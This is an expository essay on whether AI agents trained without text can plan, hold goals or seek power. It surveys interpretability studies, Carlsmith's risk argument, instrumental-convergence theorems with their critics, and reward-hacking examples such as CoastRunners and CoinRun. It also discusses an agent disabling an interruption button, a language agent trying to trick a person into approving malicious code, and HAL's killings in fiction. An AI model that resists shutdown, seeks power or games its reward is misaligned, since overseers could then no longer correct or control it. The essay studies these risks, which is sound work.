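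Rajcic and Søgaard are just as doubtful about looking for goals inside a system. Two networks can pursue the same goal by different means, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may seek something yellow without knowing anything about cheese. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. But weights are the fixed numbers left by training, and the more successful studies examine activations, the numbers a network computes as it responds to a particular situation, and test whether changing them changes the network's behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness may be useful in practice, as long as researchers are open about their assumptions.

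### Goals made of parts

A text-free agent may have goals in the measurable sense but be unable to combine them the way goals in words can be combined. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give the example of someone who wants to run a marathon and to avoid injury. She can adopt the single goal of running it uninjured, and change her training to suit. They also imagine a rat that on one occasion wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and on another wants the big cheese and a small pink one. If it comes to want all three, it needs a new route. Averaging its two old routes might lead it straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones.

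This suggests a way to look for sentence-like structure in a system without public language. An experimenter could train the maze agent to collect certain pairs of objects, then test it on new pairs and triples of those objects. If it planned efficient routes for these too, its goals would have parts that it could recombine.

Engineers usually give a text-free agent its goal through reward, which is a restricted way to express one. Abel and Ho treat reward numbers as a kind of syntax whose meaning is a preference for some ways of acting over others, and they report a proof that some preferences can't be expressed this way if reward depends only on the latest state. For example, suppose an agent always passes two junctions and we want it to turn the same way at both, whether left or right. Left-left and right-right are acceptable, while left-right and right-left are not. If each turn earns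 a fixed reward at each junction, the two acceptable routes have the same combined reward as the two unacceptable ones, because each pair of routes contains one left and one right turn at each junction. No choice of rewards can therefore make both acceptable routes better than both unacceptable ones. An English sentence can state this goal easily, but an engineer can also express it without English by making the second reward depend on the first turn.

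### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that plays Sokoban very well even though it is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no model of what its moves would lead to. It solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving. That looks like planning, but a large collection of rules of thumb might have the same effect.

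To find out, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside such a network. They counted a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They trained the network for 250 million steps of play on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. They guessed that the activations for each square would indicate which way the network would push a box off that square, if it ever did, and from which direction the network would next step onto the square.

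They tested these guesses with probes, which are simple classifiers used to predict a fact from some of a network's activations. Their probes used 32 activations per square and predicted up, down, left, right or never. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the probes themselves were not computing the solution. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

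The routes changed as the network computed. In one puzzle, the network replaced its first route, which was impossible, with a longer one. Other routes grew forward from a box or backward from a target, several at a time. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps before playing, the decoded plans became more accurate.

A probe may pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether changing that information changed what the network did. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the network normally chose the short one. In 200 puzzles the routes were for the network itself, and in another 200 they were for a box. They then altered the network's activations by adding the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the change as a success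 if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they also tried adding random patterns of similar size.

| Layer changed | Network's own route: plan pattern | Network's own route: random pattern | Box's route: plan pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Second | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Third | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

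Random patterns gave very uneven results from one run to the next, but the plan patterns did much better on average in every layer. The gap was smallest for the box's route in the first layer.

"Model-free" describes how engineers build and train a network, but this one still learned to predict the effects of its actions. It may therefore meet Butlin's condition for acting for reasons, which seemed to exclude model-free systems. The probes show where the network plans to push each box, but not whether it "wants" the boxes on the targets or something that usually goes along with that. The study also found signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in a network of a different design, but it leaves open whether networks in general learn to plan.

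### Look-ahead in chess and a target in a maze

Leela Chess Zero combines a hand-written search through possible continuations with a neural network that suggests moves. It was the strongest chess engine based on a neural network when Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined it in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They removed the search and studied the network alone, which still had a rating above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess.

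They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version of it did not. Each has one winning first move, a reply by the opponent, and a third move that follows up the first. If the network finds the first move by looking ahead, it should contain information about the third. The researchers ran the network on a puzzle, then on the same board with a small change that made a different move best. They copied the activations for a single square from the second run into the first and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the winning move.

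The square where the third move would land was unusually important. In the tenth of the network's 15 layers, replacing that square's activations would on average reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The square that differs between the boards and the square where the first move lands naturally have large effects too. Among the rest, even the most influential square in each puzzle would on average reduce 50 per cent only to about 37 per cent. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the third move, and it was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

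They traced part of the route the information takes. One component of the twelfth layer often passes the information from the third move's square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting the link between those two squares, one of the component's 4,096 links between pairs of squares, could reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less.

The network did all this from a single position. Leela normally receives the preceding positions too, but the researchers adapted it to use only the current one, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), which uses the same version, reports that it performs equally well. The evidence covers one line of play in difficult positions. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, and they don't claim that it looks ahead in every position. A later paper,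 *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), concludes that learned priors, or general expectations about which moves are good, override look-ahead in a chess network, so a network can compute a good continuation and still play a different move.

Leela is also a difficult case for definitions of agency that depend on how a system was trained. This version learned through supervised training on records of an earlier version's searches. Butlin denies that supervised systems are agents, so he would have to call the Sokoban network an agent but not Leela's, although both networks predict the results of their moves and use those predictions.

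*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), by Ulisse Mini and colleagues, studies the closest real counterpart to the maze agent, a network that had learned to find cheese in pictures of mazes. Eleven of its channels, which are grids of activations laid out like the picture, tracked where the cheese was. By altering these channels, the researchers could partly control where the network went. This comes closer to finding a goal than the Sokoban study did, because the channels mark a place to reach rather than the steps toward it. The control was only partial because the network represented the cheese's location in more than one way and pursued different goals in different contexts.

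### What a capable agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that an agent must learn a model of its environment to do nearly as well as possible on a wide enough range of goals with several steps. The proof covers agents that receive a goal as part of their input, such as reaching one state and then another. Such an agent has a model in the sense that anyone who can observe what it would choose for each goal can calculate how likely each action is to lead to each result. The proof applies to every agent that meets these conditions, whereas studies of individual networks can't show what all capable agents have in common.

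The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Imagine a stiff door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. The experimenter sets a goal that the agent can achieve in either of two ways, both of which involve pushing the door ten times. The first way succeeds if the door opens more than six times, and the second if it opens six times or fewer. The agent's first move shows which way it has chosen. The first way succeeds about 65 per cent of the time, so a good agent chooses it. If the experimenter raises the dividing line from six to seven, the second way becomes the better choice, with a success rate of about 62 per cent. She can infer from where the agent switches that the door opens about seven times in ten. If the agent can handle longer series of pushes, she can estimate the figure more precisely.

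None of this requires words, since the goal could reach the agent as a string of numbers. But the theorem has strong assumptions. According to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), the original proof assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its world, that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it makes no random choices. The 2026 paper extends the result to agents that see only part of their world and to agents that act partly at random. Agents that act partly at random must still learn a representation of their environment, although an observer can reconstruct it less accurately. The paper also shows that agents with a narrower range of skills already contain enough information for a world model.

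The original theorem doesn't apply to the Sokoban network, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, so some moves can't be undone, and because the network has learned to pursue only one kind of goal. It also doesn't apply to a maze agent that only ever looks for one target. Either agent might have a model of its world, but the theorem doesn't show that it must.

"Contain" also has a special meaning here. The proof shows that the agent's choices carry enough information to rebuild the model, not that some part of the agent stores the model and consults it. Dennett's man with the unreadable encyclopaedia had information that could not guide anything he did, whereas the information in the theorem's agent shows up in its choices. Finding out whether the agent could put that information to some new use requires examining its internal workings.

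### A language model on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), applied similar methods to a language agent. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, had to navigate grids 7 to 15 squares wide. It received each grid as text, with one symbol per square, and reasoned in words before each move. It made more mistakes on grids that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

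When a locked door blocked the way in some grids, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. They suspect that training on text taught it to associate keys with progress in games. An agent trained without text could acquire a similar habit, but only from the mazes in its own training.

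Arghal and colleagues used a probe to recover a rough map of the grid from the model's activations. The map showed the model and its goal in about the right places but showed the walls less clearly. The model's moves were the best available on this decoded map 82.5 per cent of the time. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58 per cent were right on the map. The model may therefore have been pursuing its goal on the basis of false beliefs about the grid. This comparison partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard, because it judges behaviour against the system's own information as well as the observer's description of the task. But overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did. The researchers think this may be because they reduced each blurred location to a single square. When they allowed for several possible locations, the decoded maps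 predicted the moves better than the real grid did.

Probes also decoded the model's upcoming moves. A probe predicted the next move correctly 42 per cent of the time before the model reasoned in words and 66 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Sequences of five or more moves were easier to decode before the reasoning, but even then the probe got all of the first five moves right only 7 per cent of the time. The map also became less accurate after the reasoning. The model's activations seem to become more focused on the next move.

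The evidence that these representations control behaviour is weaker than it is for the Sokoban network. Changing the activations in one layer had no effect in the positions where the probes had worked. The model's choices shifted only when every layer was changed at once, and only at certain places in the text. This doesn't show that the language agent has weaker goals. The Sokoban network is small, only plays Sokoban, and has layers with the same layout as the board. A language model may spread the same information across many layers, and it can reread the grid and its own written reasoning at every step. At present, the Sokoban network, which never processed any text, provides the best evidence of a plan that guides a neural network's behaviour.

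### Machines that do not maintain themselves

These methods look for agency in what a system does or how it works, whatever it is made of. Enactivists reject this starting point. They trace minds back to the activity by which living things keep themselves alive, and the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran has long defended a definition of agency on these lines. He and Lola Almendros apply it to language models in *Transforming Agency* (2024), with three conditions:

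1. Individuality: the system is a product of its own activity, as an animal is when it feeds itself and heals.
2. Normativity: the system generates its own norms, so that things can go well or badly by its own standards.
3. Asymmetry: the system is the source of its interactions with its surroundings and keeps them going.

A bacterium that swims toward sugar meets all three conditions. It uses the sugar to rebuild itself, and it dies if it keeps failing to find any. Barandiaran and Almendros, who describe a language model as a library that talks, conclude that it fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. Its output doesn't directly affect it, its norms come from people, and it waits for a prompt.

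Text-free agents do somewhat better on the third condition. Once someone starts it, a maze agent or a robotic vacuum cleaner moves, senses the result and moves again without waiting for a request. They do no better on the first condition, because a maze agent that never finds its target keeps running with the same weights and the same supply of electricity. They also fail the second condition, because engineers chose the target and the reward.

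Training complicates this answer. During training, the network's behavior affects how it changes, and patterns that lead to failure tend to disappear. This falls short of self-maintenance because the training software makes the changes. Kenton and colleagues reach a related result by a different argument, counting the training process as an agent and the frozen network as less than one. A system that kept learning while it acted would come closer to being an agent on both accounts.

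The second condition is the most disputable. Bacteria didn't choose their norms either, since evolution gave them bodies that need sugar. On Dretske's and Millikan's accounts, a history of learning or selection is enough to give a state a standard it can fail to meet, and a trained network has such a history. Enactivists can reply that this history gives a system nothing to lose now, whereas a starving bacterium is about to stop existing. But a bee dies after stinging an intruder, and people sometimes give up their lives for a cause. If norms that start from self-maintenance can later conflict with it, enactivists need to explain why norms that start from training can't belong to a machine.

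A machine could also come closer to meeting the first condition. A robot without language might, for example, have to find its own charging points, avoid damage and replace its worn parts, or else stop working permanently. It would still depend on factories for parts, much as animals depend on other organisms for food. Barandiaran and Almendros's conditions would not exclude such a robot for lacking language, which bacteria also lack. In their view, an agent trained without text lacks a life of its own to maintain, and teaching it to talk would not give it one.

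## What arguments about AI risk require of an agent

The network that plays Sokoban plans its moves, but nobody expects it to escape human control. An argument that some AI system could do so has to assume much more than planning. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, states these assumptions as six claims about the years up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
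2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage (more than a trillion dollars' worth, say).
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
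6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it will destroy humanity's long-term potential.

Each claim assumes the earlier ones are true. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

| Claim | What it requires of the system |
|---|---|
| 1 | The three abilities it names |
| 2 | Usefulness to the people who build it |
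| 3 | Objectives that differ, in at least some situations, from what its builders intended |
| 4 | Plans that use power as a means to those objectives |
| 5 | Enough ability to gain and keep power when people resist |
| 6 | Nothing further, since this is a judgement about how bad the outcome would be |

A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring great power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, military and political strategy, hacking and persuasion.

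A system engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The definition allows any internal algorithm, as long as this description of the system predicts what it does. The Go program AlphaGo and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and plans with it, both meet the definition, but thermostats and forest fires do not.

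A planner has strategic awareness if its model of the world covers the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. For example, it should predict the results of resisting shutdown roughly as accurately as a human would. It need not put its predictions into words, but it must use them when it plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds a related precondition, that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

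Dung reaches a similar list from his five dimensions of agency. He thinks a system must have goals to seek power at all, and would probably have to plan far ahead to disempower humanity. The danger is also greater if it can start acting by itself and affect the world without human help. He is unsure whether the ability to act for reasons matters. A system that reflects on its goals might be harder to predict, but he also cites an argument that it would be less prone to seek power in dangerous ways.

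### Power as a means to other goals

The third and fourth claims depend on instrumental convergence, an idea that Stephen Omohundro put forward in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom developed and named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps to reach another. Both argued that some instrumental goals would help with almost any final goal, so very different systems would tend to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking and acquiring resources.

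Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that fetches coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent this, even if nobody gave it a desire to survive. Bostrom held that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so making the robot cleverer would not by itself make its goals better.

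Carlsmith contrasts this danger with an ordinary accident. Radioactive material from a damaged reactor is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A system that pursued power would work against the people trying to contain it.

### Three end states against one

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, expressed part of this idea mathematically. Suppose an agent faces two doors. The left door leads to a single end state, where the agent is switched off for good. The right door leads to a room with three exits, each to a different end state. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it reaches and collects that state's reward at every step. It cares only about its long-run average reward, so it wants to reach the end state with the highest reward.

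Suppose we know nothing about the agent's goal. We can represent our ignorance by drawing the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, and the chance that the best one lies behind the right door is

1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4

The agent therefore goes right three times out of four. With n end states behind the right door, the chance of going right would be n ÷ (n + 1), or 99 per cent if n were 99.

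The argument also works without drawing rewards at random. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The off state gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and an end state behind the right door gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues count this way when they say that "most" reward functions favour the larger set of end states.

They define the power of a state s by how well an ideal agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

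power(s) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in the state itself, and V(s) is the greatest total reward available from that state onward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1. Subtracting R(s) leaves out a reward that the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If each reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single reward. The room behind the right door has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such rewards.

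Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind tend to avoid shutdown, since being off is usually one state with no way out. Their example is Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. If we keep the rules of the game but replace the score with some other reward, avoiding the nearest ghost is still usually best, because a living player can reach thousands of different outcomes. The result also applies to an agent without language, since the proof uses only states, actions and rewards.

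The theorem covers agents that always act optimally in a world with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained agents rarely act optimally in complex worlds, and they only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to many other ways of making decisions. Roughly, the extension applies if changing a decision-maker's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another.

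### From the theorem to real systems

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) denies that such results support fears of catastrophe. He argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would help it reach its goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which may seek power without wanting to destroy all their competitors.

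Thorstad also objects to counting end states. Suppose engineers replace the off state with a place he calls Dreamland, where an agent can only do harmless things such as count sheep. If Dreamland has ten end states and the right door still leads to three, the same reasoning implies that the agent will choose Dreamland ten times in thirteen. Engineers could then make an agent safe simply by adding end states to Dreamland. Alternatively, the agent might see that the ten states are much the same and treat them as one, in which case we could predict little about its choice from the number of end states.

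A defender of the argument can reply that the coffee robot's reason to stay on never depended on counting, because nothing the robot does in Dreamland will bring anyone coffee, however many rooms Dreamland has. This is a good reply, but it assumes that the agent wants something in the outside world, whereas the original argument assumed ignorance about the agent's goals.

Thorstad also objects that real agents do not get their goals at random. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He could commit many other crimes against her, so most ways of rearranging his values would make some crime the best option. But his upbringing did not assign his values at random, so it doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be a criminal. Training doesn't assign an AI system's goals at random either. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try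 to specify a good reward, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds the argument weak even if an agent's desires are random. He finds that such an agent would lean toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later, but finds no similar tendency toward the other goals on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Taking power from people might even reduce an agent's options, because it could leave fewer agents to interact with.

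Other philosophers question instrumental convergence itself. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Semler and two colleagues, argues that an instrumentally rational agent need not preserve its goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. One possible account is that promoting a goal means raising the probability of reaching it.

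Tarsney replies to Gallow and Thorstad that the claim about power is partly true. If one option lets an agent do everything that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is at least as likely to choose the first. But many pairs of options can't be ranked this way. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

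| What the agent values | Average value if it rules out one outcome | Average value if it raises the chance of one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please does better by ruling out the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please does better by making the one good outcome more likely. We can't predict which option an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals. But an agent with near-absolute power can bring about almost any outcome, so it will do well whatever it wants. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining such power. It may be of little use in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute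 power and seeking it is usually risky.

Seeking power also doesn't have to mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each go along with anyone else's suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings. This changes when agents want different things and won't give way, because one can then get what it wants only if the others can't stop it.

The strongest part of the argument is conditional. If a system has goals in the outside world that people would oppose, and a good chance of overcoming their opposition, it has a reason to seek power over them. The theorem doesn't show how likely training is to produce such goals, or how strongly a system would pursue them.

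### Free will appears in none of the premises

Carlsmith's claims do not mention free will, and assuming that the system has it would not change their predictions. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent can follow a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state. Such an agent can never act differently in the same state, yet it usually avoids being switched off.

The argument doesn't require control over one's own desires either. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips. It could be what Frankfurt calls a wanton, an agent that doesn't care which of its desires moves it. If it stopped its engineers from changing its desire for paperclips, it might have something like a second-order volition, though only as a means to more paperclips. But the engineers would have just as much trouble with a machine that stopped them from changing its settings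 without having any attitude toward its own desires.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell makes a similar point about consciousness. He imagines examining a program and finding that it will form and carry out a plan that destroys humanity. Learning that the program would also be conscious would not change the prediction. Learning that it would have free will would not change it either. Bostrom acknowledged in 2012 that a highly intelligent machine might be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponded to human beliefs and desires.

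Someone who agrees with Davidson that a machine without language has no beliefs can still accept Carlsmith's argument, which requires only that the machine have states that work enough like beliefs and objectives to predict what it will do. These states are close to what Dennett meant by belief-analogues. Free will matters more to the question of who is to blame. Fourie notes that instrumental goals complicate that question because they can lead a system to do things that are hard to trace to any particular person.

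### Unintended goals in games

Some of the best-known examples of AI systems with unintended goals come from text-free agents. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. People try to finish the race first, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players.

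That agent did what its reward encouraged. A system can also learn an unintended goal when nothing is wrong with the reward, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, and during training it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level. It seemed to have learned to move right instead of going to the coin.

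A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), shows why such results need to be compared with a baseline. Its standard agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, while a simple baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, not that it was looking for the coin.

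Langosco's team found a similar problem in mazes. They trained agents to reach a yellow line, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents tended to go for the gem, so they had apparently learned to seek the colour rather than the shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examined this preference in more than 1,000 agents, using five-by-five mazes with no dead ends. A trained agent reached a target in 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for one that moved at random. The agents detected the target through one colour channel of the image. Changing only the random seed used in training could produce a different preference.

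More varied training can prevent some of these mistakes. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), they placed the coin at random within the last 20 per cent of each training level. Their agent could find the coin anywhere in a level. *CoinRun* describes another method, in which the agent kept learning in the new levels without reward information. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

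These experiments show that a system can learn an unintended goal without language. They don't show that such a system will seek power, since the boat would have done nothing to stop someone switching it off. Thorstad says no known example comes close to the kind of failure the argument for catastrophe needs, and many involve very simple systems. One agent learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. He thinks language models are less likely to make such mistakes, because any current one can explain what is wrong with hoarding keys. But being able to explain a mistake doesn't guarantee avoiding it, and the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested on grids sometimes picked up a useless key.

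### What text-free agents lack

The racing boat and the maze agent fall far short of strategic awareness. They know nothing about people or institutions, so they can't work out who might interfere with them or what those people would do. They also can't persuade anyone, whereas a language agent can at least try. In a safety test that Fourie describes, one tried to trick a person into approving malicious code.

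They also have no model of themselves as machines that someone can switch off, but they can still learn to disable a particular switch. Suppose the maze agent earns 10 points for reaching its target, but a light beam across the shortest route stops it half the time. It can disable the beam by pressing a button, which requires a detour that lowers its score by 2 points.

| Route | Average reward |
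|---|---|
| Straight through the beam | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| By way of the button | 10 − 2 = 8 |

If training counts interrupted runs as failures, it will favour agents that press the button to prevent interruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) includes a test of this sort. The agent needs to know only that pressing the button leads to more reward, not that it is a machine. An agent that knows only this would not expect an engineer in another room to pull the plug, but a system with strategic awareness could foresee that without ever having experienced it.

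### Whether these abilities need language

The claim that no system could have these abilities without language is stronger than the claim that language is the most efficient known way to get them. The stronger claim is more plausible for some abilities than for others.

The argument that an agent needs language is weakest when applied to having a model of itself. A robot with cameras could learn that its body stops moving when a certain cable comes loose, just as it learns that a cup falls when pushed off a table. Bermúdez would say that the robot can't consciously think about its own goals without sentences. But it could protect a goal without doing so, by avoiding events that it expects would make it stop pursuing it.

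Understanding people is a harder case. Chimpanzees keep track of what a rival can see, and adults without a language live and work among others. The homesigners in Nicaragua, however, had trouble predicting what someone with a false belief would do. A machine without language might therefore learn enough about people to hide from them or get around a guard. It would have much more trouble predicting institutions. A bank's response to a letter depends on its contents, so a system that couldn't interpret the letter would lack most of what it needed to predict that response.

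The stronger claim is therefore plausible for a system that could outmanoeuvre a government, because governments work through language. Such a system would not have to start with human text. It might learn a language by watching and listening to people, as children do, but it would then no longer be a system without language.

Persuading people with reasons also requires some way to express them. A machine could influence people without one by rewarding them, frightening them or feeding false readings to their instruments. Carlsmith also doesn't require a system to be good at every task on his list. A machine that couldn't persuade anyone might still be better than any human at engineering.

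There is better evidence for the weaker claim. Human text is not always the best source of skill, as Chai and Railton illustrate with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers argued that it improved as they removed human input. Self-play works for games because a computer can play millions of them and determine exactly who won. Nobody has a comparable simulator of courts, markets and armies. But human writing contains a lot of information about how people behave, how institutions work and how engineers shut machines down, so training on it gives a system some knowledge of all three.

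Today's most capable general systems learned from the written record. In *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that the leading systems are quickly developing the ability to deceive, persuade, plan far ahead and break into computers. They would prefer a general system with no goals of its own to the obvious safeguard of building less general systems and using them only in specialised fields. A strategically aware system is therefore likely to be a language agent for now, but only because text is such an easy source of the knowledge it needs.

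### Weapons and trading programs

Narrow systems without language can still do serious harm. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent many unintended orders to the stock market and cost the firm more than 400 million dollars in about 45 minutes. An armed drone that selects targets from camera images could kill people by mistake, and large numbers of these drones could kill many people.

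This risk differs from losing control of a general agent. The trading software did its damage with the access the firm had given it, and it did nothing to keep that access when people intervened. Carlsmith argues that such harm is easier to limit, because a system that doesn't seek power has only the power it already has. The harm can still be serious if people have given the system a lot of power, or if it acts faster than they can respond. People may also use it to do harm on purpose, and Dung notes that even an AI system with little independence could help some people suppress or kill others. Limits on what a system may do, automatic shutoffs and human approval address these dangers more directly than asking whether the system seeks power.

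The two kinds of risk can also combine. Carlsmith allows a system with advanced capabilities to consist of many smaller systems, so a language agent might direct drones or trading programs that process no language themselves. The drones would not need to understand people or know that anyone could switch them off, as long as the agent directing them did.

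## Autonomous machines in fiction

In popular fiction, a dangerous machine usually has strong desires. It becomes conscious, speaks, claims a will of its own and turns on the people who made it. Arguments about AI risk require only a capable planner whose goals conflict with ours, and they don't depend on free will. Several of the most famous stories depart from the usual pattern and come close to these arguments.

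Fictional intelligent machines are much older than computers. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report written with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, traces them back to Homer's *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus has loyal golden servants with intelligence and voices. The report takes Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) as the model for later stories of rebellion, although its creature is biological.

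### Five rebellions

Frankenstein's creature can act before he can speak. Alone in the forest, he finds food, keeps a fire going and discovers that it burns. He then hides beside a cottage and learns language by watching and listening to the family inside. When he speaks to the blind father, the old man is kind to him, but the son comes home and beats the creature. By the time he demands a female companion from Frankenstein, he has already killed Frankenstein's young brother. Language lets him argue for his demand, but resentment at his rejection makes him dangerous. At the end of the novel, he calls himself "the slave, not the master, of an impulse" that he detested. Frankfurt's unwilling addict is in the same position, so on Frankfurt's account the creature takes his revenge without free will.

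Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot" for artificial workers grown from a kind of living matter. The factory sells them as labourers without feelings or a will. A visitor named Helena wants them to be more like people and persuades one of the scientists to alter some of them. One altered robot, Radius, refuses to work for humans and says he wants to be their master. The robots eventually kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. The robots can talk even while they are obedient, so speech can't be what turns them against people. They rebel after they come to resent people and want to rule them.

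HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs a spaceship and talks with its crew. When HAL reports a fault that the astronauts can't find, two of them shut themselves in a small craft, where HAL can't hear them, and discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips through the window. It then kills four of the five crew members and refuses to let the last one back aboard, telling him that the mission is too important for him to jeopardize. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, HAL also had orders to hide the mission's real purpose from the two astronauts, which conflicted with its design as a truthful source of information. HAL says it is afraid as the survivor disconnects it, and it may be conscious. Either way, its mission and the threat of disconnection are enough to explain the killings, much as an errand gives Russell's coffee robot a reason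 to stay switched on.

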